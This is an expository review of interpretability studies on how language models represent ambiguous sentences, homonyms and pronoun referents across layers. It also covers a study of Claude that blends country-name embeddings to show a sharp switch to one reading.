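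None of these experiments probes for both parses at "ran" or later words and compares the results with an unambiguous control. Ding trained a probe to tell subjects from objects, and it was 96% to 99% accurate on sentences punctuated differently from its training examples. But it used only the vectors at the noun phrase, which the model computes before it reads "ran". The older probe that Eisape and colleagues applied at the disambiguating word returns only one parse, so it can't show whether another also survives.

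The closest evidence comes from replacing the vectors at "ran into the woods" with those from the comma version. In Pythia-2.8B, this removed about a quarter of the effect, so these positions may carry some of the wrong parse. In the largest models, the correct parse has a strong opposite effect at these positions, which could hide a small contribution from the wrong parse.

Later positions can carry other kinds of discarded information. Ding gave nine models statements such as "The meeting is on Thursday. Correction: The meeting is on Monday", followed by "To confirm, the meeting is on". In eight models, "Thursday" still influenced the answer more than it did in a control where Thursday was the day of a dinner. For six of the nine models, this influence remained when the answer was blocked from attending to the original statement, but disappeared when all later positions were blocked from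 attending to it. In these six, the later positions, including the correction itself, had carried the old day forward to the answer. In the other three, including Qwen2.5-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, the answer drew at least partly on the original statement itself.

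## Words with two meanings, layer by layer

When the clue comes before an ambiguous word, as in "the river bank", researchers can follow the vector at "bank" from one layer to the next. *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (Scott, Pat and Liesaputra, 2026) compares pairs of sentences that use the same word with different meanings. It tests GPT-2 Small (12 layers), Llama-3.2-3B (28 layers) and Qwen2.5-32B (64 layers).

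### Two measures of difference

*Homonyms* have unrelated meanings, like the two meanings of "bank", while *polysemes* have related ones. The polysemes in this study had all gained a newer meaning, such as the computer device for "mouse". The language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 drafted the sentences, and the researchers edited them. After some checks, they had 156 to 167 homonym pairs and 86 to 94 polyseme pairs for each model.

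At every layer, they took the vectors at the ambiguous word in the two sentences, $h_A$ and $h_B$, and calculated their *cosine distance*:

$$d(h_A, h_B) = 1 - \frac{h_A \cdot h_B}{\lVert h_A\rVert\,\lVert h_B\rVert}$$

The distance depends on the vectors' directions but not their lengths. It is 0 if they point in the same direction, 1 if they are at right angles and 2 if they point in opposite directions.

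The second measure uses the *logit lens*, which applies the model's final conversion step to a vector from an earlier layer. The result is a probability for every possible next token, as if the model had stopped at that layer. If $P$ and $Q$ are the predictions for the two sentences, the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* measures how far apart they are:

$$D(P \parallel Q) = \sum_i P_i \log \frac{P_i}{Q_i}$$

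It is 0 when the predictions are identical, and has no upper limit.

### Closer vectors, more different predictions

The table shows the results for homonyms. The GPT-2 figures are means and the others are medians. Some divergences in the larger models were infinite, so the researchers ranked those models' values from 0 (smallest) to 1 (largest).

| Model | Measure | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
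|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | Cosine distance | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Cosine distance | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Cosine distance | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.42 |
| GPT-2 Small | KL divergence | 2.1 | 10.7 | 16.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | KL divergence (rank) | 0.14 | 0.46 | 0.82 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | KL divergence (rank) | 0.14 | 0.53 | 0.89 |

In all three models, the two uses of a word differed most in the middle layers and then became more similar, while the predictions kept diverging. Polysemes showed almost the same pattern. Scott and colleagues conclude that the late layers still distinguish the meanings, but in a way that cosine distance doesn't capture well. They suggest that this explains why Capone and colleagues (2024) found little relation between models' ratings of how similar two uses of a word are and the similarity of the models' internal vectors for those uses.

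The late convergence is only partial. In GPT-2, the late vectors are still more than twice as far apart as the early ones. In Qwen, the distance rises steeply again in the final layer, which feeds the output. The researchers also chose the boundaries between early, middle and late layers after looking at the results, which makes the differences between them look clearer than they might otherwise.

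Vectors can become closer in direction while their predictions become more different, because the KL divergence between the predictions depends on the vectors' lengths as well as their directions. Suppose a model has only two possible next words, and each vector lists their scores. The vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a cosine distance of 1 and a KL divergence of 0.46, using natural logarithms. The vectors (10, 5) and (5, 10) have a cosine distance of 0.2 but a KL divergence of 4.9.

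Part of the late rise in divergence may come from growth in the vectors' length from layer to layer. A transformer normally rescales its last vector to a standard length before converting it into probabilities, but Scott and colleagues don't mention this step in their description of the logit lens. Without it, longer vectors would make the predictions more extreme, even if they held no more information about the word's meaning. In some of the late predictions for Llama and Qwen, one token did have almost all the probability.

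### What comes before the ambiguous word

These results can reflect meaning only if the words before the ambiguous word indicate its sense, and in many of the pairs they don't. Take "The bank of the river was muddy" and "I need to go to the bank to deposit money". When the model reaches "bank", it has processed only "The bank" in the first sentence and "I need to go to the bank" in the second. These words make the two vectors differ, but they give little indication of which kind of bank is meant.

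Some pairs are identical up to the ambiguous word. "I need a pen for writing" and "I need a pen for pigs" must give the same vector at "pen" in every layer, so the distance and the divergence there are both zero. The same is true of "They have a cast for acting" and "They have a cast for healing", and of two sentences that begin with "The crane". The researchers accepted only pairs whose predictions had a divergence above 0.5, so they must have checked these pairs' predictions at a later word.

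Scott and colleagues argue that each word's vector already reflects the context that settles its meaning. That is true for pairs such as "The car trunk holds luggage" and "The tree trunk grows tall", but not for the bank or pen sentences, where the word's meaning is still unresolved. The averages combine both kinds of pair.

The researchers ran a control with Llama to check that the differences weren't just due to word order. They compared the same word in reordered sentences, such as "cat" in "The cat chased the mouse" and "The mouse chased the cat".

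| Median cosine distance in Llama-3.2-3B | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homonym pairs | 0.483 | 0.546 | 0.482 |
| Reordered sentences | 0.113 | 0.223 | 0.190 |

The homonyms were further apart in every layer, so a change of position or grammatical role can't account for the whole difference. But the reordered sentences contain nearly the same words, while the sentences in most homonym pairs contain quite different ones. A better control would use a word with one meaning in two unrelated sentences, such as "The shore of the lake was muddy" and "I need to go to the shore to collect shells". If "shore" differed as much as "bank" did, the distance would not be due to ambiguity.

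The control also weakens the evidence linking ambiguity to the middle layers. Distances for words like "cat", which mean the same thing in both sentences, also peak in the middle layers and then fall, by about 15% compared with 12% for the homonyms. The gap between the two rows is largest in the early layers (0.37) and shrinks to 0.32 in the middle layers and 0.29 in the later ones. These are only differences between medians, but they suggest that the distance for any word in two different contexts may normally peak in the middle layers and then partly fall.

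### Swapping and erasing vectors

For activation patching, Scott and colleagues copied the vector at the ambiguous word from one sentence into the other, one layer at a time. The word had to be at the same position in both sentences, which left 66 to 86 homonym pairs per model. More of these pairs have an early clue, as in "The steep bank holds the water" and "The local bank holds my money". The researchers then counted how many of the model's ten most likely next tokens matched those of the sentence the vector came from.

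| Matching tokens, homonyms | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 34% | 77–79% | 96–97% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 28–34% | 73–78% | 95–96% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 23–24% | 66–69% | 95% |

The early figures are not evidence of an effect, because the two sentences could share up to 40% of their top tokens without any swap. Scott and colleagues take the late figures as evidence that the late vectors determine the output, even though those vectors look more similar. Whether this is a discovery depends on where they took the predictions, which they don't specify.

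A vector in the last layer can only affect the prediction at its own position, because no later layer can carry it to other words. If the researchers had taken the predictions at the end of the sentence, late swaps would have had little or no effect in the many sentences that continue after the ambiguous word. A match of 95% or more therefore implies that they mostly took the predictions at the ambiguous word. In that case, a swap in the final layer has to produce the other sentence's prediction, even for an unambiguous word such as "shore" or "the", because the model computes the prediction from that vector alone.

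The middle layers are more informative. There, the copied vector already determines about two thirds or more of the top tokens, even though several layers follow and attention can still bring in earlier words from the new sentence. By then the vector evidently contains most of the context that the model uses to predict the next word, but that context isn't always about meaning. For example, "book" is a noun in "Please read my book about science" and a verb in "Please help me book a flight". Copying the vector could change the prediction just because different kinds of word follow nouns and verbs. Many of the patching pairs have this problem.

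In a third experiment, the researchers set the vectors at one layer to zero and measured how much the differences between the two uses shrank in the layers above. In GPT-2, erasing an early layer removed nearly all the difference on every measure, while erasing a late one reduced the cosine distance by only about 10%. Qwen was similar, with the effect dropping at around layer 30. In Llama, erasing a layer reduced the cosine distance by no more than about 14% on average but almost completely removed the divergence between predictions, even in late layers.

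Scott and colleagues found no explanation for Llama's behaviour, and they didn't test the differences between models statistically. Erasing a vector removes the word's identity and grammar along with its meaning, so these results are better evidence of how well each model works after the erasure than of where it determines the word's meaning.

### The best layer in other models

Ma, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Layer-wise Representations of English and Chinese Homonymy in Pre-trained Language Models*, used the comparison that is missing from the Llama control. They studied 100 homonyms, with ten sentences for each of the two meanings, and checked whether uses with the same meaning were more alike than uses with different meanings. They converted cosine similarity into degrees and subtracted a baseline for randomly chosen words, since vectors in some layers are similar whatever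 the words are. Their *disambiguation score* is

$$\text{D-score} = \text{similarity}_{\text{same meaning}} - \text{similarity}_{\text{different meanings}}$$

A score of 10 means that, after the correction, two uses with the same meaning are on average 10 degrees closer together than two uses with different meanings. Same-meaning uses also come from different sentences, so a difference in wording alone should not raise the score.

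Across 21 models, the researchers found no single depth that was best at separating meanings. The following results are for English.

| Model | Highest D-score | Where it occurred |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 9.6 | Layer 9 of 12 |
| GPT-2 XL | 15.8 | Layer 48 of 48 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.9 | Lowest third of the layers |
| DeBERTa-v3-large | 25.3 | Layer 12 of 24 |

The Qwen2.5 models (all far smaller than the 32-billion-parameter one) peaked in the lower to middle layers and then declined, much as Scott and colleagues found. Llama's scores also fell after an early peak, then reached a second, smaller peak later. But the two largest GPT-2 models separated the meanings best in their last layer, so the meanings don't converge in the late layers of every left-to-right transformer. The best layer can also vary within a model. With Chinese homonyms, GPT-2 XL peaked at layer 29 rather than its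 last.

DeBERTa has a fraction of Llama's parameters but a much higher score. It belongs to the BERT family, whose models use the words on both sides of a word, so a clue after the homonym can help it but not Llama. Some of its advantage may come from this rather than from better handling of ambiguity. Half of the homonyms also had meanings in different parts of speech, so even the D-score partly measures grammar.

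*Evaluating Contextualized Representations of (Spanish) Ambiguous Words* (Rivière, Beatty-Martínez and Trott, 2024) uses 102 Spanish nouns in 812 pairs of short sentences. For example, *aceite* means cooking oil in *Compró el aceite de oliva* ("She bought the olive oil") and engine oil in *Compró el aceite de motor*. The words that show which meaning is intended come after the noun, but the BERT-style models in this study can still use them. In BETO, a Spanish model with 12 layers, cosine distance best separated same-meaning pairs from different-meaning pairs at layer 6.

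They also asked people to rate how related the two uses were, from 1 to 5. BETO's distances accounted for 35% of the variation in these ratings at layer 7 and 36% at layer 12. The upper layers therefore lost no information relevant to the ratings, even though the gap between the two groups was largest at layer 6. This supports Scott and colleagues' view that distances can shrink without information being lost. However, BETO's best layer had a correlation of 0.61 with people's ratings, compared with 0.77 between one person's ratings and the average of everyone else's. *Capacity Constraints and the Multilingual Penalty for Lexical Disambiguation* (2026) applied a similar method to other models and found none that exceeded human agreement.

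The late layers of a left-to-right model may separate meanings less because they have to predict the next word. Near the output, the vector at "bank" may therefore contain less about "bank" itself. Liu, Kong and colleagues (2024) found that Llama 2 encodes word meaning more strongly in its lower layers than in its higher ones. But next-word prediction would not explain why GPT-2 XL separates English homonyms best in its last layer.

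### Invented homonyms

The use of existing words in a model's training text is unknown and uneven. Regneri, Scheller and Laue (2026), in *Compact Language, Complex Model Shifts*, avoided this problem by inventing homonyms and training small, six-layer GPT-2 models from scratch on recipes or children's stories. They merged pairs of unrelated words, so that "structalade", for example, could mean either marmalade or structure. In the models they examined for disambiguation, 50 such words replaced half the occurrences of the original words.

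The test compared a neutral sentence, "This is another structalade, like the other one", with one that settled the meaning, "This is another structalade, like the other marmalade". The researchers took the vectors at the end of each sentence. They then measured how far the second sentence had moved towards a reference sentence with "marmalade" in place of "structalade". Let $x_0$ be the vector for the neutral sentence, $x_1$ and $x_2$ the vectors for sentences that settle on the first or second meaning, and $y_1$ and $y_2$ the vectors for the two reference sentences. The shift is

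$$\tfrac{1}{2}\Big[\big(\cos(x_1, y_1) - \cos(x_0, y_1)\big) + \big(\cos(x_2, y_2) - \cos(x_0, y_2)\big)\Big]$$

The vectors moved towards the correct meaning in the middle layers. Regneri and colleagues conclude that this is where the models resolve homonyms. They found no such shift for invented general terms such as "papango", which could mean mango or papaya. They note that this could be because the vectors for mango and papaya are so similar that a shift would be hard to detect.

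The sentence that settles the meaning contains the word "marmalade" just before the point of measurement. Its final vector could move towards the reference sentence only because both contain that word, even if the model never connected "structalade" with marmalade. Replacing "structalade" with an unrelated word, as in "This is another table, like the other marmalade", would show how much of the shift comes from the shared word alone.

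In neutral sentences, the vectors were closer to the more frequent of the two meanings. In the recipes, "marmalade" occurs 6,673 times and "structure" 334 times, so a bias towards marmalade is unsurprising. This bias could mean that the model defaults to the common meaning, or that it combines both meanings in proportion to their frequency. People also favour common meanings, but in the priming experiments they briefly activated rare ones too.

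### The losing meaning within a single use

None of these comparisons can show whether "bank" in "the river bank" still carries any trace of the money meaning, because they measure the difference between two uses, and each use may also contain the other's meaning. For example, let $r$, $m$ and $s$ be perpendicular vectors of length 1 that represent the riverside meaning, the money meaning and what all uses of "bank" share.

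| | Vector in the river sentence | Vector in the money sentence | Cosine distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each use keeps half of the losing meaning | $r + 0.5m$ | $m + 0.5r$ | 0.2 |
| Each use has only the winning meaning | $2s + r$ | $2s + m$ | 0.2 |

The distance is the same whether the losing meaning survives or disappears. Late convergence could therefore mean that the losing meaning has grown stronger, that both vectors have gained something in common, or neither. Regneri and colleagues measured movement towards the correct meaning, but not whether the vector also moved away from the other one. Patching doesn't help either, because it copies the whole vector, including any trace of the losing meaning.

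*Putting Words in Context* (2019) was an early attempt to examine how a model represents individual uses of a word. Aina, Gulordava and Boleda probed an LSTM's internal vectors for the word's general meaning and its meaning in the particular sentence, and found a good deal of both. The general information could include the meaning not used in the sentence, but it could also be little more than the word's identity.

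*Trick or Neat* (Karamolegkou, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) found that probes could detect ambiguity from models' internal vectors even though the models did not reliably identify it when asked. But a vector can encode that a word is ambiguous without encoding either of its meanings.

A direct test would need a probe for the money meaning. Researchers could train it on words with only one relevant meaning, such as "lender" and "shore", and apply it to "bank" in "She sat on the river bank". If the probe's money score were higher for "bank" than for "shore" in the same sentence, the money meaning would still be decodable, and the scores in each layer would show whether it fades. The training examples must not include "bank", because the probe could learn to associate the word itself with money. It could then give a high money score in any layer that still identifies the word, whichever meaning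 the model had selected.

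## Pronouns with two possible referents

In "Anna frightened Beth because she was easily startled", the *referent* of "she", meaning the person the pronoun stands for, could be either woman. This kind of ambiguity differs from the earlier ones because the sentence names both candidates. "She sat on the river bank" doesn't mention money, so a trace of the money meaning in a model's vectors would be informative. Finding a trace of Anna in the vectors for the first sentence would be uninformative, because the vector at "Anna" identifies her whatever "she" means, and every later position can attend to it.

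The vector at "she" might be tied, strongly or weakly, to one woman's name or to both. It might also encode only that "she" refers to a single female person, which leaves the choice open. A model loses little by leaving it open, since it can look up both names again when a clue arrives.

### A preference that a later clause overturns

"Frightened" is an *implicit causality* verb, meaning it creates an expectation about who caused the event. People usually continue "Anna frightened Beth because" with something about Anna, and "Anna feared Beth because" with something about Beth.

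Upadhye, Bergen and Kehler (2020), in *Predicting Reference*, describe a theory in which people combine this expectation with another one, about how often speakers use a pronoun for each person instead of repeating the name. For a referent $r$,

$$P(r \mid \text{she}) = \frac{P(\text{she} \mid r)\,P(r)}{\sum_{r'} P(\text{she} \mid r')\,P(r')}$$

Consider the sentence "Anna frightened Beth because she was easily startled." In one experiment, people referred to the subject next 85% of the time after a verb like "frightened" and "because", which gives Anna a starting weight of 0.85 and Beth 0.15. If speakers use "she" for 80% of mentions of a subject and 40% of mentions of an object, Anna's weight at "she" is 0.68 out of 0.74, or 92%. If "was easily startled" is 40 times as likely to follow when "she" is Beth, Beth's weight then rises from 8% to 78%. Anna remains possible because the grammar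 doesn't rule her out.

In a left-to-right transformer, the vector at "she" can't reflect this later clue, so evidence about what happens after it has to come from "startled" and later positions. If a model kept both referents, researchers could expect results like these:

| Measurement | At "she" | After "easily startled" |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | Components that link pronouns to people give weight to both names | Later positions still draw on "Anna" as a candidate for the startled person |
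| Probe for the referent | Both women get a substantial score in the same sentence | Anna still scores higher than in a control |
| Next-word predictions | Continuations that fit either woman are likely | Some likely continuations still treat Anna as the startled one |

A suitable control is "Anna frightened Bob because he was easily startled", where Anna is also named but is never a candidate for "he". Only the part of Anna's score above her score in this control could come from her having been a possible referent.

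Even with a control, attention to both names could come from the model comparing them and then choosing one. The model's predictions have the same weakness here as they do for garden-path sentences, since two likely continuations don't show that the model represents both readings.

### Which referent models prefer

Most studies measure which person a model favours. Upadhye and colleagues gave GPT-2 large and Transformer-XL, another left-to-right transformer, sentences about a man and a woman, such as "John aggravated Mary because". They compared the probabilities of "he" and "she" as the next word, using 20 verbs of each type and 12 pairs of people. Each pair also appeared in reverse order, so that a general preference for one gender would cancel out. The table gives the share of probability on the pronoun matching the subject.

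| What follows the first clause | GPT-2, "aggravated" type | GPT-2, "praised" type | Transformer-XL, "aggravated" type | Transformer-XL, "praised" type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full stop | 59% | 66% | 51% | 51% |
| "because" | 63% | 42% | 61% | 45% |
| "and as a result" | 31% | 47% | 43% | 50% |

Verbs like "aggravated" should make the subject more likely to be mentioned next, and verbs like "praised" the object. When the sentence ended with a full stop, neither model showed this difference. They also responded only weakly to other kinds of verb. People mention the subject next 84% of the time after sentences like "The man jogged to the woman", compared with 51% after "The man handed a gift to the woman". GPT-2's figures were 63% and 54%.

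Upadhye and colleagues conclude that the models' predictions mostly don't resemble people's. The "because" row is more favourable than this suggests, since GPT-2's figure for the subject was 21 percentage points higher after "aggravated" than after "praised". But its 63% after "aggravated" is still well below the human 85%.

Davis and van Schijndel (2020), in *Discourse structure interacts with reference but not syntax in neural language models*, also found an effect after "because". They tested 246 verbs in 6,888 sentences about a man and a woman. In GPT-2 XL, verbs that favour the subject lowered the surprisal of the pronoun matching the subject, and verbs that favour the object lowered the surprisal of the pronoun matching the object. Transformer-XL showed only the first effect, and 25 LSTMs showed practically no effect.

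Later models have much stronger preferences. In *Do large language models resemble humans in language use?* (2023), 95% of ChatGPT's completions referred to the object after verbs like "feared", and none did after verbs like "scared". The figures for Vicuna, an open model, were 91% and 1%.

These experiments measure whom a model will mention next, which is only one part of interpreting a pronoun. When the sentence names a man and a woman, the pronoun's gender shows which one it refers to. *Leveraging Human Production-Interpretation Asymmetries to Test LLM Cognitive Plausibility* (2025) tests next mention and pronoun interpretation separately. It has models continue a sentence either from "because" or from "because" followed by a pronoun that could refer to either person.

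Other studies test whether models respond differently when the referent is unclear. *AmbiCoref* (Yuan, Malaviya and Yatskar, 2023) compared sentences such as "Abby told Brittney that she upset Courtney", where "she" could be either of the first two women, with versions that replace "upset" with "hugged", where "she" is Abby. People were less sure about the ambiguous versions, but most of the systems tested, which link pronouns to the nouns they stand for, gave similar output for both. *Correct-Detect* (2025) gave AmbiCoref sentences to language models three times each and measured how often the answers agreed. Ambiguity changed the consistency of people's answers about four times as much as it changed the models'.

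Language models answer inconsistently when asked directly about ambiguity. *Can LLMs Detect Ambiguous Plural Reference?* (2025) asked Aya-Expanse-8B and Qwen2.5-7B to list every possible referent of a pronoun, choose one from a list, or say whether the pronoun was ambiguous. *A Circuit for Plural Reference* (Dang, Nouwen and Poesio, 2026) reports that the models' answers depended heavily on the prompt.

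*It Depends* (2025) uses questions such as "Why can it fly?" after a passage that mentions a helicopter, an owl and a drum. Answering for both the helicopter and the owl would not show that a model had kept both referents, because it could have found them by going back to the passage when the question arrived.

### What the pronoun's vector is tied to

Sorodoc, Gulordava and Boleda (2020), in *Probing for Referential Information in Language Models*, built a probe that measures the connection between a pronoun and earlier words. It applies the same learned transformation to the model's final-layer vectors for the pronoun and for each of the 60 preceding tokens. If $o_t$ is the result for the pronoun and $o_i$ the result for an earlier token, the probability that the pronoun refers back to that token is

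$$p_i = \frac{e^{o_i \cdot o_t}}{\sum_j e^{o_j \cdot o_t}}$$

This probe suits the problem better than one that detects whether a vector contains "Anna", because its score depends on both vectors. Sorodoc and colleagues trained it on 4,949 pronouns from news and other written text, and tested it on 45,665 pronouns. It found a correct earlier mention 75.9% of the time for Transformer-XL and 64.8% for an LSTM. Choosing an earlier copy of the same pronoun was correct 61.3% of the time.

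The probe was less accurate when the preceding text contained pronouns for other people or things.

| Pronouns with another referent in the preceding text | Transformer-XL | LSTM | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.8% | 74.9% | 100% |
| At least one | 73.8% | 61.3% | 32.0% |
| At least one of the same gender | 48.6% | 40.9% | 15.7% |
| At least one identical pronoun | 49.1% | 39.7% | 20.3% |

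The baseline is the average share of preceding pronouns that have the right referent. The probe did better than this baseline whenever there was a rival referent, so the vectors contain information about who "she" refers to as well as about gender and number.

The scores can't show whether the vectors were linked to both candidates, because Sorodoc and colleagues counted only whether the most probable token was correct. A probe that gave the right person 50% and the other candidate 45% would score the same as one that gave them 95% and 1%. Some errors may also be unavoidable, because the people who annotated the correct answers had the whole text, whereas the vector at the pronoun can't reflect any clue that comes after it.

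Davis and van Schijndel studied the choice between two candidates more directly. In sentences such as "The mother amused the girl because she", both nouns fit the pronoun. The verb "amused" favours the mother, but changing it to "applauded" favours the girl. At each layer, the researchers measured the correlation between the vector at "she" and the vector at each noun.

In layers 15 to 47 of GPT-2 XL's 48 layers, the representation of "she" was slightly more similar to that of the subject after verbs that favour the subject. The verb had no significant effect on the similarity between "she" and the object. In layers 12 to 18 of Transformer-XL, the verb affected only the similarity between "she" and the object. The LSTMs showed no effect.

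In GPT-2 XL, the result for the subject is easier to interpret than the result for the object. "The mother" comes before the verb, so its vectors are identical in both sentences, and any change in similarity must come from "she". "The girl" comes after the verb, so its vectors can change too, which could hide a change in the pronoun's vector. The missing effect for the object therefore doesn't show that GPT-2 XL still links the pronoun to the less likely candidate.

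Similarity between unaltered vectors is also a crude measure of reference. Without training a probe, Sorodoc and colleagues chose the earlier token whose vector was most similar to the pronoun's. For Transformer-XL, that token was correct only 48.5% of the time. Vectors were also similar for other reasons, including when the tokens were close together in the text or were the same word.

*Picking BERT's Brain* (2020) found that BERT's vector for a pronoun reflects its referent more than another noun in the sentence. But grammar ruled out the other noun, so the paper did not test how BERT handles pronouns with two possible referents.

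### Interventions on attention

Dang and colleagues used activation patching to study how individual *attention heads*, the separate components of an attention step, affect a model's choice of pronoun. One set of 300 openings resembled "When John saw Mary and her sister, he waved at", which can continue with "them" or "her". A second set replaced the sister with a bike, which makes "them" unlikely. The researchers copied the output of individual heads from the bike version into the sister version and checked whether "them" became less probable.

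Researchers identified attention heads that link mentions of the same person, others that recognise a group, and others that select the pronoun. The last kind attends to the people the model is about to refer to and directly affects the prediction.

This experiment shows why attention to two names is weak evidence of two readings. If the model predicts "them", attention to Mary and her sister fits a single reading in which John waved at both. The model also outputs the pronoun here rather than reading it, so researchers can't examine a vector for an ambiguous pronoun. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) has a related limitation, since it studies which pronoun a model uses for a person, not which person a pronoun refers to.

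*Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020) measures which referent a model favours after a pronoun has appeared. In one of its sentences, "she" refers to a nurse under the stereotypical reading. The continuation "was caring" fits the nurse and "was screaming" fits the other person, so the ratio of their probabilities measures the model's preference. The study changes "she" to "he" and separately alters the attention weights at the pronoun to find out how much those weights contribute to gender bias. The method could locate attention heads that link a pronoun to a person. However, the ratio measures only the balance between the two referents, not whether the model represents both.

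### Testing the rejected referent

Nobody appears to have tested whether a model still links a pronoun, or the words after it, to a rejected referent once a later clause has made the correct one clear. Ding's garden-path experiments make it plausible that the vector at "she" would still affect later text, but they did not include ambiguous pronouns.

*What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) uses a method that others could adapt to ambiguous pronouns. Its prompts give two people or things, each with an attribute, and then name one of them again. The researchers average the model's vectors at this last position, once for prompts that repeat the first name and once for prompts that repeat the second. In new prompts, with names not used for the averages, they subtract one average from the vector at that position, add the other, and check whether the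 model switches to the other attribute.

Researchers could compute the averages for pronouns from sentences in which gender settles the referent, such as "Anna frightened Bob because she" and "Bob frightened Anna because she". Swapping these averages at "she" in the sentence about Anna and Beth would show whether the vector there affects the choice of referent. To test whether a tie survives, researchers would have to intervene at "startled" and later positions instead.

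A swap alone would not be enough, because it changes both candidates together. Suppose the model represents the choice as one number, +1 for the subject and −1 for the object. A value of 0 could mean that both women are still candidates or that the model has recorded neither. Researchers would need a separate measure for each woman, which they might get by comparing each average with sentences in which the pronoun refers to a third person. They could then remove only the pronoun's link to Anna after "easily startled" and see whether the model's predictions or answers changed.

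## Blended word inputs and the switch to one reading in a Claude model

If language models had something like ignition, their early layers would follow the evidence for a reading smoothly, and their later layers would switch to one reading. This is hard to test with natural ambiguous words, because nobody knows how to write a sentence in which exactly 55% of the evidence favors the river meaning of "bank". In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic, which develops Claude, instead mixed the input vectors of two words in exact proportions. The test almost certainly used Claude Sonnet 4.5, because the paper reports results for that model unless it names another, and it names none for this test.

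### The Jacobian lens and the J-space

The paper also introduces the *Jacobian lens*, or J-lens, a tool for finding which words a model is ready to output. The logit lens, which Scott and colleagues used on homonyms, works poorly in low layers, where vectors don't yet have the form that the model's final conversion step requires. The J-lens translates the vectors into that form before applying that step.

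A Jacobian is a table of slopes. Each entry here gives the change in one number of a final-layer vector when one number of an earlier vector changes slightly. Let $h_{\ell,t}$ be the vector at layer $\ell$ and position $t$. Gurnee and colleagues average the slopes over 1,000 pieces of ordinary text, over all positions $t$, and over every position $t'$ from $t$ onwards:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad \text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

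"Norm" rescales the final vector, $W_U$ turns it into a score for every token, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities. Leaving out $J_\ell$ gives the logit lens.

In any single text, a direction might make "France" more likely for reasons specific to that text. Averaging across texts mostly removes such effects, leaving directions that tend to make the model say "France", now or later, in many different contexts. A word's direction can affect the answer even when the model isn't about to say that word. For example, when asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, Sonnet 4.5 answers "8", but swapping its J-lens direction for "spider" with the one for "ant" changes the answer to "6".

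Every token has its own direction at each layer, called its J-lens vector. There are more tokens than numbers in a vector, so with enough J-lens vectors one could build almost any vector. The *J-space* therefore contains only weighted sums of a few J-lens vectors, usually no more than 25, with no negative weights. The J-space component of a vector is the nearest such sum, and the rest is outside the J-space. The J-space component accounts for at most 10% of the variation in the model's vectors.

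This small part has a large effect on answers. In one test, the model silently picked an item from a category, such as a sport, and the researchers swapped in a different item before it answered. Swapping only the J-space part of the items' vectors put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped only the part outside J-space, scaled to the same size.

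Other tasks hardly depend on the J-space. When the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space while the model read a Spanish passage, the model named the language as French but continued writing in Spanish. Baars's theory allows for a similar division, in which a losing reading guides routine processing but not answers about meaning. The experiment shows that a model can divide information this way, but it did not test rival readings.

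The paper reports 25 evenly spaced layers and numbers them from 0 to 100, so "layer 38" means 38% of the way through the model. J-lens readouts are mostly noise in the first third of the model. Gurnee and colleagues call layers 38 to 92 the workspace range. Above layer 92, the lens mostly shows the next word.

### Mixing two countries

In the mixing test, the model reads a sentence such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___", with a mixture of two countries in the gap. If $e_A$ and $e_B$ are the input vectors for the two country names, the mixture is

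$$e(\alpha) = (1-\alpha)\,e_B + \alpha\,e_A$$

If A is France and B is Japan, then $\alpha = 0$ is Japan, $\alpha = 1$ is France, and $\alpha = 0.5$ is an equal blend. For each of the 640 combinations of 16 country pairs and 40 sentences, the researchers raised $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 and recorded the vector at the gap in every layer.

They then measured how far each vector had moved from Japan towards France. Let $h_0$, $h_1$ and $h_\alpha$ be the vectors that the same layer produces for Japan, France and the mixture. The paper describes its measure, the *projection share*, in words. The usual formula for such a measure is

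$$\text{share} = \frac{(h_\alpha - h_0)\cdot(h_1 - h_0)}{\lVert h_1 - h_0\rVert^2}$$

For example, suppose Japan is at (2, 1), France is at (6, 4) and the mixture is at (3, 3). The step from Japan to the mixture is (1, 2), and the step from Japan to France is (4, 3). The dot product of the two steps is $1\times4 + 2\times3 = 10$, and the squared length of the second step is $16 + 9 = 25$. The share is 10/25, so the mixture lies 40% of the way from Japan to France.

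This calculation doesn't involve the J-lens, so any faults in the lens can't have produced the results for the whole vector.

### A smooth response, then a switch

| Layers | Share for the whole vector | Countries in the J-lens readout |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | Rises roughly in proportion to $\alpha$ | Neither ranks high |
| A little higher | Becomes steeper | One appears for a pure input, but not for an even mixture |
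| From about 38 | Stays near 0 or 1, with a sharp switch in between | One appears even for the most ambiguous mixture |

To measure how sharp the switch is, Gurnee and colleagues calculated the *transition width*, the change in $\alpha$ that takes the share from 10% to 90%. If the share equalled $\alpha$, the width would be 0.8. For the steep curve with $k = 100$ that illustrated ignition earlier, the width would be about 0.04.

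They calculated the transition width separately for the part of the vector along the two countries' J-lens vectors and for what was left after removing the 16 strongest J-lens vectors. Both widths fell steeply between about layers 21 and 42. The J-space width was always somewhat smaller and levelled off earlier.

Most of the layers in that stretch lie below 38, where the workspace range begins, so the model starts to favour one country before the J-lens gives clear readouts. Gurnee and colleagues take the sharp switch at layer 38 as evidence that this boundary reflects a real feature of the model and not an artefact of the lens. The widths support the less precise claim that the choice develops over roughly a fifth of the model's depth and is nearly complete when the workspace range begins.

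The researchers also checked for the averaging problem that complicates the Pythia results. For each pair of countries, they chose the $\alpha$ that was most ambiguous on average and looked at the sentences one by one.

In early layers, the shares clustered near 0.5. About halfway through the model, most J-space shares were near 0 or 1, while many shares for the rest of the vector were still near 0.5. By the middle of the workspace range, both sets of shares had split into two groups, and the split was clearer in the J-space shares.

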